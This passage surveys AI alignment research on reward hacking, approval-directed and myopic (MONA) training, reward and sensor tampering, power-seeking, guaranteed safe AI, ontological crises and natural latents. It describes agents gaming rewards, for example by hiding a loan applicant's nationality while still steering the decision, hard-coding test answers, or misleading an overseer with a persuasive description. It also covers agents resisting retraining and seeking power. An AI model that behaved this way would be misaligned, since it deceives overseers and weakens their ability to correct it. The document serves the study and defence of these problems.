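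The result depends on where the approval comes from. In another loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and the outcome served as approval for the summary. The reward hacking returned, because the agent learned to write summaries that didn't mention nationality but led the fixed copy to use it. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval must depend on whether an action seems good to the overseer rather than on its consequences.

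### What the short horizon costs

An overseer cannot approve of an action for reasons that nobody yet understands. In a 2016 game against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move, known as Move 37, that experts at first thought was a mistake and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would struggle to produce such a move. The same restriction also excludes harmful strategies that the overseer would not understand, and a designer cannot lift it only for the beneficial ones.

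MONA agents can still surpass their overseers. If approval equals the total reward an expert would go on to earn after the action, the trained agent earns at least as much of that reward as the expert, because it picks the best next step at every point and the expert may not. If approval instead equals what the best possible policy would go on to earn, MONA finds an optimal policy. But when the reward is flawed, the optimal policy may be a hack, and MONA would then learn the hack from this approval. In Camera Dropbox, the approval came from an agent that pursued the intended goal.

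A designer can also compromise by training the agent on rewards over a short horizon of the next few steps. In Camera Dropbox, longer horizons produced more reward hacking, but when the approval was noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Longer horizons were safe when blocking the camera took more boxes. In practice, nobody knows how many steps the simplest hack needs, so the horizon has to be a cautious guess.

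It is not known how much MONA reduces performance on ordinary tasks. Models trained with it did better than the alternatives by the true measure, but the tasks were chosen because models exploit them under ordinary training. A reader asked about other tasks in a comment on Farquhar, Lindner and Shah's post about the paper, *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*. The reply was that the team had struggled to get any multi-step reinforcement learning to work on more realistic tasks and had since moved on. In January 2025, before METR's findings on o3, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time.

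### A learned stand-in for the overseer

*“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (Byrnes, March 2026) tries to defend approval direction without relying on iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), the method Christiano had proposed for building it. IDA trains a model to imitate a person who has help from copies of an earlier model, and then repeats the process. Byrnes doubts that IDA could produce very powerful AI, but thinks the idea of approval direction may still be sound.

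He discusses two difficulties that Demski had raised. First, an agent considers far more plans than people could rate, so it needs a learned model to stand in for the overseer, and that model may mispredict the overseer's feedback. Second, a model limited to the overseer's knowledge can't evaluate a plan that relies on physics the overseer doesn't know.

Byrnes finds a human parallel in pride. Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex would love Hugh's praise, but the thought of tricking Hugh into believing that Alex is honest repels him, because he imagines how Hugh would react to the trick. This suggests that an imagined judge can keep a capable mind from manipulating the real judge. The example doesn't show that the imagined judge stays accurate, since Alex may be wrong about what Hugh values. A commenter similarly objected that nothing corrects imagined approval when it departs from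 what is actually good. Byrnes says he has no plan for turning the parallel into a safe AI system.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried learned approval on a very small scale. In the data released with the original paper, the reward hacking rate was 91.5% for ordinary training and 0% for MONA. Heath did not repeat the full training, so this checks the published result but does not replicate it. He then replaced the ideal approval with two simple classifiers that estimated how likely an action was to be part of intended behaviour or of a hack. The best agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under ideal approval.

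Heath ran most configurations only once and trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that usually fails at everything has little opportunity to hack, so the 0% hacking rate is weak evidence of safety. The classifiers also had to learn what a hack looks like, whereas MONA's main attraction is that the overseer doesn't need to know.

### Persuading and assisting the overseer

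Under MONA, the system still has a reason to make its present action look good. In the diamond room, guarding was worth 0.70 and hanging the photograph 0.25. Suppose the system describes the photograph as a "security panel" and convinces the owner that it gives the diamond an 85% chance of staying. The owner then rates the plan at 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80 and approves it over guarding. The system doesn't need to control any later observation, because its description has already misled the owner.

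Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into one step. Their programming model sometimes wrote code that simply listed the expected answer to each test. They argue that such hacks are easier to detect if designers keep each step small enough to evaluate. They also warn that a trained model might pursue long-term goals of its own, even though MONA gives it no incentive to do so.

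The shopping chatbots that Liang and colleagues trained on immediate ratings show how serious persuasion within a conversation can be. Hindsight ratings largely solved that problem, but MONA rules them out because they can reward plans that manipulate the outcome. The two results are compatible because the shopping simulator did not receive the conversation, whereas the fixed copy in the loan experiment read the agent's summary. Hindsight therefore seems safest when the agent's words cannot reach whatever produces the outcome.

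Supporters of approval direction reply that the overseer can have help. Christiano would give Hugh more time, powerful computers, human assistants and advice from earlier approval-directed agents. In the discussion of MONA, one commenter suggested that models argue for and against each step until a person is convinced. The person would also mark down steps that are hard to understand, even if they are correct. Another proposal, made in reply to a different objection, was to show the overseer the immediate result of each action. An overseer who wrongly approves a click on a restaurant's menu could then approve going back, so the agent would be inefficient but not useless.

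An overseer's assistants can also introduce risks. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who consults a prediction market about a loan summary. Traders who spot the nationality hidden in the summary would correctly predict a high score but have no reason to disclose the cheating, so the overseer would approve the summary.

The experiments provide little evidence about whether assistance would be enough. In all of them, the approval came from language models, simple classifiers or calculated values, and none trained an agent on approval from a human overseer who had help. They support the claim that shortening the horizon removes the incentive for multi-step hacks much more strongly than they support the claim that assisted people could judge the steps of a system more capable than themselves.

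## Goals defined on the agent's model of the world

A designer can define an agent's goal on what the agent believes about the world, instead of on human approval, which depends on what a person believes. Hibbard proposed this in 2012 as a remedy for the delusion box, a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. He gives the example of his dogs, which he can't currently see. He infers that they are resting in the kitchen and judges how happy they are from that inference.

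### Utility in two steps

Hibbard's agent begins by choosing a model. Given its history h, it picks the program q with the highest value of

P(h | q) · 2^(−|q|)

where |q| is the program's length in bits. The second factor is the same weighting by length that AIXI uses. The chosen program has internal states, which produce the observations but need not appear in them. Let q₀ be this program and z a possible sequence of its internal states. The utility of the history is then

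u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q₀) · u(h, z)

The sum includes a score for every sequence of hidden states consistent with the history, weighted by that sequence's probability. An agent with an accurate model gains nothing by faking the picture, as with the belief-based score in the diamond room.

Hibbard's first example is a world of three bits, s, r and v. At each step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The new s is 1 if the previous r and v differed and 0 if they matched, except that with probability 0.01 the result is reversed. The agent observes s and v but never r. It can also flip a switch that replaces both observations with values it chooses, effectively a small delusion box. At each step it guesses a bit, and its utility is 1 if the guess equals r and 0 otherwise.

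During a training period, the agent has to discover that r exists. The two readings usually run through a cycle of seven pairs of values. Two bits have only four combinations, so they can't store a position in a cycle of seven. If the agent overwrites the readings for a few steps and then stops, the cycle usually resumes at the point it would have reached without the interruption, so something other than the readings must store the position. Hibbard wrote a program that tried 1,458 combinations of equally short rules and starting values, and only the true rule reproduced the cycle.

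With its readings intact, the agent always knows r, because r is the value of s that it read one step earlier. If it overwrites the readings, it has to calculate r from old data, and it can't see the occasional random flips. After one step, its next guess is right with probability 0.99. This probability drops to 0.96 after seven steps and 0.72 after 70, and eventually falls to 0.5. The agent gains nothing from overwriting the readings, because its utility doesn't depend on them, so it leaves the switch alone. An agent with the goal of seeing a 1 in the second reading would use the switch, because the true value of v is 1 only about half the time and the switch can make the reading 1 at every step.

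In a second example, the agent has to predict a bit that it can observe directly. The bit keeps its value for four steps and is then redrawn at random, so an agent that watches it predicts three steps out of four with certainty and guesses on the other. Its average utility is (3 × 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875, compared with 0.5 for an agent that overwrites the reading.

Hibbard acknowledges that two examples don't prove anything about a broad class of agents, and that the argument weakens in a deterministic world, where an agent that has learned an accurate model can calculate the hidden variables without further observations. Such an agent still gains nothing by deluding itself, but it has no reason to protect its sensors, and it might break a camera that was in its way. The same could happen in a world with some randomness if the variable that matters rarely changes. The approach also assumes that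 the designer's description of a variable, here "the one that neither reading shows", matches the right variable in the learned model.

### When the model itself can change

Hibbard's utility function takes its input from a model that the agent keeps learning, so a change to the model can change what the agent pursues. Everitt and colleagues examine this problem with *belief-based rewards*, which depend on the agent's belief state. They consider two models that both assign 90% probability to the world being in state 1 and 10% to state 2. One stores this belief as (0.9, 0.1), and the other reverses the order, as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that reads the first number as the probability of state 1 works properly with the first model. With the second, it rewards the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world has changed.

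An agent that plans for such changes has a motive to preserve its present model, just as the TI-considering agent has a motive to protect its reward function. It might therefore resist further training, even training that would make its predictions more accurate. It would not have this motive if someone updated the reward function to match the new model.

The remedy is again a TI-ignoring design, in which the agent plans as if its current model will choose all its later actions. If it also doesn't treat future models as evidence about the world, it has no motive to preserve or alter the model. Everitt and colleagues show this assuming that the reward function is fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. The developers then have to keep the model and the reward function compatible themselves, because this agent won't object if they install a model for which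 the reward function gives the wrong rewards.

Even if the agent's model is stable, the reward function has to read the agent's beliefs correctly. In the diamond room, guarding the diamond scores 0.70, and hanging the photograph carries a penalty of 0.05. Suppose the agent correctly believes that the unguarded diamond has a 30% chance of staying, but the reward function misreads this belief as 90%. Hanging the photograph then scores 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85, so the agent hangs it. Any reading above 75% would have the same result. Better knowledge of the world would not help, because the agent has no false belief.

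The agent's beliefs must also contain the relevant fact. Training a model to predict observations encourages it to represent that fact only if later observations could reveal it. In the grid world of Everitt and colleagues, the fake diamonds can later be cleared from the agent's view, so a good predictor has to track where the real ones are. A reward function can then exclude the fakes. If the task's outcome is often unclear, the designer can reward the agent only when its history makes success evident, which gives it an incentive to gather evidence.

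Everitt and colleagues conclude that belief-based rewards, combined with planning with the current reward function, can remove an agent's incentive to tamper with its reward function or its inputs. The designer still has to write a reward function that describes the right task.

### A state-based goal that rewards self-delusion

Making utility depend on the state of the world is not enough to rule out tampering, because the agent's sensors are part of the world. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) divides the state s into an inner state, such as the position on a chessboard, and a delusion function d, which describes how the agent's sensors change the reward. Working sensors leave the reward unchanged, while sabotaged ones might turn every reward into 1.

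If the utility depends only on the inner state, two actions that lead to the same chess positions with the same probabilities have the same value, whatever they do to the sensors. The agent then has no incentive to sabotage them. But a designer could also write

u(s) = d(u′(s))

where u′(s) is the reward that a chess judge would give. This is a perfectly good function of the world state, and it reaches its maximum when the agent sets its sensors to turn everything into 1. Any goal about a present reading can be rewritten in this way as a goal about the state of a sensor. "The picture shows a diamond" is a fact about the world too. A state-based objective therefore prevents tampering only if it refers to the right part of the state.

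Everitt and Hutter also consider goals that depend slightly on the sensors. If changing the sensors can alter the utility of a state by at most ε, an agent can gain at most ε by deluding itself. If utility runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, the agent would give up at most 0.01 of real value to do so. One way to keep ε small is to score every part of the world by the same local rule and add up the scores. If the sensors occupy one part in a thousand, corrupting them can falsify only a small share of the total. This works for a goal such as counting happy people wherever they live, but not for a goal about a single diamond, and it requires the agent's representation of the world to be laid out roughly like the world itself.

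### Goals that no observation reveals

A utility function over hidden states can refer to things the agent will never perceive. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Vanessa Kosoy gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to a malaria charity to save someone in Africa. Alice will probably never see the result, but her goal makes sense.

Some goals of this kind are impossible to learn. Suppose a machine has two levers. One puts the world into a good state worth 1, and the other puts it into a bad state worth 0, but the two states produce identical observations forever. If the agent starts with no idea which lever is which, it can never find out from experience, and it can expect only 0.5 per step.

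Researchers measure such a failure as *regret*, which is how much less reward an agent gets than one that knew the true environment from the start. Here the regret is 0.5 per step and never shrinks. Replacing the hidden reward with the agent's own expectation of it removes the regret from the calculation, since both levers then give a reward of 0.5 and no agent could do better. But the expected utility of every policy is the same as before. A belief-based reward can therefore hide a failure to learn.

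Kosoy's solution is to define states by their observable consequences. Two situations count as the same *instrumental state* if every course of action would lead to the same probabilities of future observations in both. The reward must depend only on the instrumental state and vary continuously with it, and the reward of a random mixture of two states must be the corresponding average of their rewards. Kosoy proves that a reward function meets these conditions exactly when some experiment that eventually ends gives an unbiased estimate of the reward for the state in which the experiment began.

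Kosoy imagines a case where the experiment may destroy what it measures. A box contains scrap metal and mechanical arms, which an agent controls with levers on the outside. Opening a shutter shows the agent whether it has made any paperclips, but also makes the arms thrash and ruin them. An agent that values paperclips should open the shutter occasionally to learn how the levers work, then keep it closed so that the paperclips survive, even though it can't see them.

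Kosoy proves an upper bound on the regret for a simpler setting, in which a robot sees everything but doesn't know what some of it means. For example, it might have to sort gold and silver balls by weight without knowing which metal is heavier. The proof requires that experiments have a bounded average length and that the world allow no irreversible mistakes.

These rewards can't express every reasonable goal. A robot bodyguard might have to block a bullet and be destroyed so that its client can escape. If the robot receives the same blank observation forever after it is destroyed, all the situations that follow are one instrumental state, so the reward can't depend on whether the client survived.

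Under this definition, a photograph in front of the lens won't fool the agent if the experiment includes looking behind it. But if the agent could lock itself into a simulation that responded to every future action just as a room with a diamond would, the simulation and the real room would be the same instrumental state and earn the same reward. The agent would then have no reason to prefer the real diamond. Letting the reward depend on the history as well could solve this, because the history may show the agent entering the simulation. Kosoy calls such rewards semi-instrumental and points out that every behaviour is optimal under at least one of them.

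### How the type of objective affects power-seeking

The same flexibility matters for the common worry that capable agents will seek power whatever their goals are, because power is useful for most goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2021) proves a version of this for agents that see the full state. It shows that certain symmetries in an environment are enough to make optimal policies tend to keep their options open. Alex Turner later found that the strength of this tendency depends heavily on what the utility function takes as input.

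In a small example, an agent can switch itself off or stay on. In each of the next ten steps, it presses one of four buttons, and each button puts a different picture on a screen. If the agent is off, it can still press the buttons, but the screen stays blank. If we start with a utility function that has a single best outcome and reassign its values to the outcomes in every possible way, the best value lands on each outcome equally often. We can therefore compare staying on with switching off by counting the outcomes each allows.

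| What the utility function scores | Outcomes when off | Outcomes when on | Share of variants that favour staying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last picture | 1 | 4 | 80% |
| The whole sequence of pictures | 1 | 1,048,576 | 99.9999% |
| The whole sequence of actions and pictures | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 50% |

In the last row, pressing the buttons in a different order counts as a different outcome even when the screen is blank. There are as many ways to value what the agent does while off as while on, so the tendency to stay on disappears. Turner concludes that optimal behaviour for a typical utility function of this kind looks like random twitching.

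The first two rows differ because one function scores only the final condition and the other scores everything the agent has seen. The count is the same whether the score depends on the screen or the world behind it, so a state-based goal is not safer in this respect merely because it is about the world. A goal over actions and observations is not safe in general either. The 50% describes all the variants together, and a designer who picks one to get something done may well pick one that favours staying on.

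The counts also assume that every reassignment of values is a goal someone might specify, but designers usually choose from far fewer goals. Suppose they can set only the weights on two resources, and the agent loses one unit of each resource on one path and gains one unit of each on the other. Swapping the weights never changes which path is better, so the argument cannot show which path is better under most such goals.

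Trained systems are also rarely optimal. Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption of optimality and show that a decision-making process tends to seek power if it is *retargetable*, which roughly means that changing its settings can redirect it to other outcomes. Turner has since called the analysis of utility functions practically irrelevant to alignment, because real policies are not optimal and reward functions are not goals. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But he thinks the claim may not predict much, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they give.

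### Specifications checked against an explicit model

In the proposals so far, the agent learns its own model, and the designer has to hope that the goal refers to the right part of it. Another approach is to write down a model that people can inspect. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of such proposals with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may set an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than rule harm out.

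For the diamond room, the specification might require that the diamond stay in the room with probability at least 0.75. Under the model, this probability is 0.80 if the agent guards the diamond and 0.30 if it hangs the photograph, so the verifier accepts the first plan and rejects the second. The verifier does not use the camera's picture, and a more persuasive description of the photograph would not change the result. The specification is a constraint, not a quantity to maximise, so a separate objective can choose among the plans that pass.

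The proof guarantees safety only to the extent that the model is accurate. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a thief has a copy of the key, and a thief with a key always takes the diamond. If the model omits this, every step of the proof can be correct even though the real probability that a guarded diamond stays is 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64, which is below the limit. A capable system that searches for plans could make such errors more dangerous, because it may find plans that look safe only because of something the model omits. Designers can reduce this risk by letting the model represent its own uncertainty, for example by requiring a plan to be safe under many different models. But if the requirement covers too many models, no useful plan will pass.

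The specification is also hard to write. "The diamond is in the room" is easy to express once the model has a variable for it, but "nobody comes to harm" would require a model of people and what harms them. Better tools for automated proof would make verification easier but would not provide that model. The approach is therefore most practical for systems that engineers can already model well, such as parts of a power grid.

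Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency began funding work on these ideas in 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. In 2026 the approach is still at the research stage, and developers of the leading general-purpose models continue to rely on human feedback, automated checks and testing.

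## Matching a goal to the right hidden variable

Every proposal that scores a learned model's beliefs, from Hibbard's utility function to belief-based rewards, needs a way to specify which variable in the model stands for the diamond. People who write a model themselves know what its variables mean, but a learned model's variables have no names, and the model can predict perfectly even if none of them is the one the designer has in mind.

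### Two models that fit the same observations

Suppose the diamond is in a sealed safe with a lamp on the outside, and the lamp's colour depends partly on whether the diamond is inside. Each day the system either locks the safe or patrols the corridor, and in the evening the lamp shows green or red. To keep the arithmetic simple, each day is independent of the others. Over thousands of days, the lamp is green on 70% of the days when the system locks the safe and on 60% of the days when it patrols. Both of these models fit:

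| Probability | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Green lamp if the diamond is inside | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Green lamp if the diamond is gone | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Diamond inside after locking | **0.75** | 0.6 |
| Diamond inside after patrolling | 0.5 | **0.8** |
| Green lamp after locking | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Green lamp after patrolling | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If utility is 1 when the diamond is inside and 0 otherwise, the system should lock the safe under Model 1 and patrol under Model 2. More days of the same kind can't settle the matter, because both models give every sequence of lamp colours the same probability. The data determine only the left side of

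P(o | a) = Σₛ O(o | s) · P(s | a)

and many combinations of the two factors on the right give the same total.

An extra assumption can help. Suppose the system reads the lamp twice each evening, and the two readings are independent once the hidden state is given. If x and y are the probabilities of green in the two hidden states, then

P(two greens | a) = (x + y) · P(green | a) − xy

Suppose both readings are green on 52% of the days with locking and 40% of the days with patrolling. The two equations give x + y = 1.2 and xy = 0.32, so the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.4. These percentages rule out Model 2, which predicts 55% for locking. But they don't show which of the two states has the diamond, because swapping the states' names changes no prediction. Someone could find out by opening the safe, putting the diamond in and watching the lamp.

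Statisticians have studied this problem for *latent variables* in general. According to *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* (2024), one can hope to learn the true model only if no other model in the class under consideration generates the same observations, up to certain symmetries such as the swap of names. The simplest example in the paper is recovering independent sources from linear mixtures, such as separate voices from several microphones. Other methods use side information, several views of the same scene, or interventions, or they restrict how hidden variables can produce observations. *Disentangling Continuous-Time Latent Dynamics* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes strong results of this kind for processes that move in discrete steps, and uses shifts in a process's random component to extend them to continuous time.

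These guarantees hold only if the real process belongs to the assumed class. The calculation with two readings, for instance, assumed exactly two hidden states and a lamp that the system's actions don't affect. Interventions need weaker assumptions, but people can set a hidden variable to a known value only if they have some way of checking its value.

### When the agent replaces its model

An agent whose goal refers to the right variable can lose that variable as it learns. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent that believes in classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not basic or sharply defined objects and may not appear at all. Its goal may have no clear meaning in its new *ontology*, the set of objects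 and variables in which it describes the world. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*.

AIXI never has such a crisis, because its goal refers only to the rewards it receives, and every model it might adopt has to predict those. But such an agent may try to manipulate its reward, so de Blanc prefers to translate the goal. Let U(s) be the utility of a state in the old model, and let φ(s | s′) be the probability that state s′ in the new model corresponds to s. The new utility is then

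U′(s′) = Σₛ φ(s | s′) · U(s)

To find φ, he searches for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that let either model simulate the other. Translating a state into the other model, predicting the effect of an action there, and translating the result back should give nearly the same answer as predicting directly in the original model. The two models should also give the same observations for a state and its translation.

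He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs of the search, the old ends matched the new ends, and the new middle square matched the old second and third squares with a probability of about one half each, so the agent still goes to the right end. If its goal had been to stand on the old second square, the same translation would give a utility of 1 to the new second square and about 0.5 to the middle one. That is a reasonable guess, but the old goal gives no grounds for valuing a square that was not in the old model.

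De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models. By design, it matches states by how they behave and ignores their names. In the example of the safe, an agent that switched from Model 1 to Model 2 would match the states mainly by how often the lamp is green. It would then treat the new "diamond gone" as the old "diamond inside" and keep locking the safe, even though patrolling would protect the diamond better under Model 2.

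### Values that refer to people's own models

People's goals also refer to variables in a model. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, observes that people value things such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, which they infer from what they see and hear. Like Kosoy's malaria donor, they care about how these things actually are, even if they never find out. But these variables belong to people's own models and may not correspond to anything in the world. Wentworth gives the example of a person who wants ghosts to be happy.

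An AI system that is supposed to help this person inherits the errors in the person's model if it plans with that model. If it uses a better model instead, the goal is undefined because that model contains no ghosts. The *pointers problem* is to work out which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables that people value, and what "correspond" means here.

Asking people to rank outcomes does not avoid the problem. Suppose a system shows someone pictures of possible worlds, and some of these worlds include a mass killing in a remote country. The person ranks a world low only if its pictures happen to show graves, so the system may conclude that killings should stay out of the news. Asking the person to rank actions instead is limited by what the person knows, as with approval-directed agents. Wentworth points out that genetic engineering might not fit into a premodern thinker's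 model of the world.

Some variables do seem to have a counterpart. The concept of a tree picks out a pattern that occurs in many places, and examining one tree helps to predict others. Even an alien with a very different model could notice this. Many cases lie between trees and ghosts. In a follow-up to *The Pointers Problem*, Demski (2021) uses depression as an example. People talk about depression as a single hidden condition that causes symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. A system that models all these links might have no variable for depression. It should still help people with depression, and not adopt the goal of convincing them that it is gone.

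Wentworth looks for the most faithful translation between the two models. Demski objects that there may be no good translation, and that the system should then fail gracefully instead of using the best one available. He would have the system use models that people themselves believe track the things they care about. For example, a patient may trust an outstanding psychiatrist's judgement of how depressed they are more than their own. The system's estimate should agree with the truth as the patient conceives of it, not with the patient's estimate, which the system could change by persuasion. This standard lets a system be better informed than the people it helps, but it depends on those people being right about whom to trust, and a capable system might be able to influence whom they trust.

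Demski also gives a harder version of the ghost example, in which someone justifies honesty, diligence and family loyalty by the wishes of ancestral ghosts. If this person learns that there are no ghosts, they could keep the values and drop the explanation, give up everything that depended on the ghosts, or try to work out which values they would have held anyway. They may not trust their own first reaction. A better model of the world would not settle which response is right, so the person would need help with a philosophical question as well as a factual one.

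### Why labels on model states are not enough

A system could perhaps learn the right variable from examples. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski considers a system that builds a model of the world only to predict well. A separate classifier then learns from labelled examples which states of the model contain a properly built bridge.

This has advantages over a classifier that sees only camera pictures. As with Hibbard's agent, the system should gain nothing by playing a video of a bridge to its own camera, even if nobody trained the classifier on this trick. After an ontological crisis, engineers could retrain the classifier on the original examples, using the states of the new model.

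But the labelling also happens in the world, so a sufficiently detailed model includes it. The positive examples could then be either bridges or situations that this system's labellers recorded as bridges. The second hypothesis always fits the labels at least as well, because it matches them even where the labellers made mistakes.

Suppose ten of 1,000 labels are wrong. Under the bridge hypothesis with an error rate of 1%, the probability of these labels is 0.99⁹⁹⁰ × 0.01¹⁰, or about 2⁻⁸¹. Under the recording hypothesis, it is 1. If the system gives shorter hypotheses more weight, as AIXI does, the recording hypothesis ends up more probable unless its description is more than 81 bits longer. Another thousand labels with the same error rate would add another 81 bits to this margin. If all the labels were correct, the two hypotheses would fit equally well, and the choice between them would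 depend on the system's starting assumptions.

In the earlier diamond example, staged fakes with correct labels could rule out the hypothesis that the goal is a picture of a diamond. They can't rule out the recording hypothesis, because that would take an example that the labellers both did and did not record as a bridge. A system that learned this hypothesis could have reason to influence the labellers or their records instead of building anything. Research on eliciting latent knowledge faces a similar problem with a "human simulator", which reports what a person would believe.

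Demski concludes that people have to give a different kind of feedback. He suggests that they judge the system's hypotheses directly, or classify imaginary cases. For example, an imaginary world could contain a bridge but no labellers. Only the intended hypothesis would classify this as a bridge, so one answer distinguishes it from the recording hypothesis. Demski is not sure exactly how this should work, and he notes that it requires explaining the system's learned model in terms that people understand, which is itself a hard problem.

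Answers about imaginary cases also do not rule out some rival hypotheses. One is "whatever people would call a bridge when they read the system's description of it". This fits the answers as well as the intended hypothesis does, but it goes wrong whenever a description is misleading. People could exclude it by judging the hypotheses directly, if they understood what they were judging.

### Variables that different models share

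People could understand a system's hypotheses more easily if they knew that some of its variables must match their own. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when there is such a guarantee. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Alice's variable Λ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

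- *Mediation*: once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy*: X₁ alone is enough to determine Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas in a closed container roughly meets both conditions. Measuring any moderately large portion of the gas reveals the temperature. Once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one portion gives almost no further information about a distant portion.

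The theorem assumes that the hidden variables in both agents' models satisfy mediation. Alice can then be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. If it is, X₁ and X₂ each carry all the information about it. Bob's variable accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ share, so it determines Alice's. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ as his hidden variable, which satisfies mediation because nothing about X₁ is uncertain once it is known. He could also use X₂. If Alice's variable is a function of every variable Bob might use, it must therefore be recoverable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

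The result still holds approximately when its conditions hold only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin of unknown bias flipped in two batches of 1,000. The side that comes up more often in one batch nearly always does in the other. Averaged over all possible biases, the remaining uncertainty is about 0.058 bits. By the theorem, any variable that mediates between the batches, such as the coin's bias, then determines the more common side to within about 0.12 bits.

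In Model 1 of the safe, whether the diamond is inside mediates between two readings of the lamp, but it is not a natural latent over them, because one reading leaves it uncertain. It is very nearly a natural latent over two batches of 1,000 independent readings taken while the diamond's position stays the same. Each batch would be about 80% green or about 40% green, which shows whether the diamond is inside. Any agent that agreed with Model 1 about these batches and explained their connection would then have the distinction between the diamond being inside and not being inside somewhere in its model.

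The guarantee covers only the variable that the chosen observations share. If two cameras face a photograph of the diamond, the variable their pictures share describes the photograph. Two agents could translate this variable perfectly even if neither has a variable for the diamond. Someone therefore still has to choose observations that depend on the thing the goal is about. A natural latent may also not exist for a given pair of observables. In the exact case, one exists only if some quantity can be computed from either observable and accounts for all the dependence between them.

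Slight disagreement about predictions can also break the guarantee. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) describes a channel that carries a million random bits. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other that the two are unrelated, but each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰. By a standard measure, their predictions differ by only about 50 bits. Yet the first agent's natural latent contains the whole message, while the second's is empty. Constructing the latents differently fixes this example, but the known general bound is weak. One commenter doubted that this is a flaw, arguing that a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can rightly change how researchers divide the brain into parts.

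A looser definition of natural latents allows ones that the observations do not fully determine. In August 2025, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* presented a proof that whenever a latent of the looser kind exists, one of the stricter kind exists with a comparable error. Alfred and Jeremy, in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, report finding a fatal flaw in that proof after working through it for about 20 hours. A new proof followed in August 2026. The translation theorem does not depend on either proof.

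It is much less clear whether the things people value most are natural latents. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) notes that work on the theory keeps returning to examples such as gases, dogs and biased coins, and very rarely discusses friendship, loyalty or goodness. A commenter on that post suggests that even "chair" may be a problem. Rocking chairs, stools and aeroplane seats have little in common physically, and are grouped together because one person can sit on them. If human values are like this, an agent with different needs might have no reason to use the same categories.

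### What capable agents must have learned

A system can't pursue a goal about a variable that its model lacks. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that agents with broad enough abilities must have learned how their environment works, however they were trained. Their agent sees the full state of a finite environment in which it can get from any state to any other. It receives goals made up of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, possibly with alternatives. For each such goal, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Anyone who can watch how the agent responds to different goals can then estimate the probability P of any transition between states, with an error of at most

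√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a perfect agent and a transition with probability 0.5, the error is at most 0.10 when n is 51 and at most 0.01 when n is 5,001.

The method offers the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose a button opens a door with an unknown probability, and the agent has to press it 20 times. Its first move commits it to betting either that the door will open at most k times or that it will open more than k times. If the true probability is 0.35, a perfect agent bets on "more than k" for every k up to 6 and on "at most k" from 7 upward. An observer can infer from the switch at 7 that the probability is close to 7/20, without looking inside the agent.

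Richens and colleagues tested a version of this on agents in a random environment with 20 states. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the estimates still improved with n at about the predicted rate. The theorem does not extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, because they can act optimally without their behaviour revealing anything about the transition probabilities.

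The theorem shows that the agent's behaviour encodes this knowledge. It doesn't show where the knowledge is stored or whether the agent plans with it. The agent also doesn't have to know every causal relation, because when two parts of the state change at the same moment, the transition probabilities are usually not enough to tell which one influences the other. The most important limit for goals about hidden variables is that the proof takes the states as given and fully visible. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about latent variables to be equally flexible when it sees only part of the state.

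*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* partly answers this question by extending the theorem to agents that may act randomly and see little or nothing of the state, if δ is below one half. Even if every state looks the same, the agent must know the hidden transition probabilities to choose the better bet. After that first choice, it can do as well as possible by moving at random because the goals have no deadline.

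However, the goals in this extension are defined over the true hidden states, so whoever trains or tests the agent on them has to know when a hidden state has occurred. Designers don't know this when what looks like the diamond might be a photograph. If the goals are defined over observations instead, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world, and how much of the world it would still have to know is an open question.

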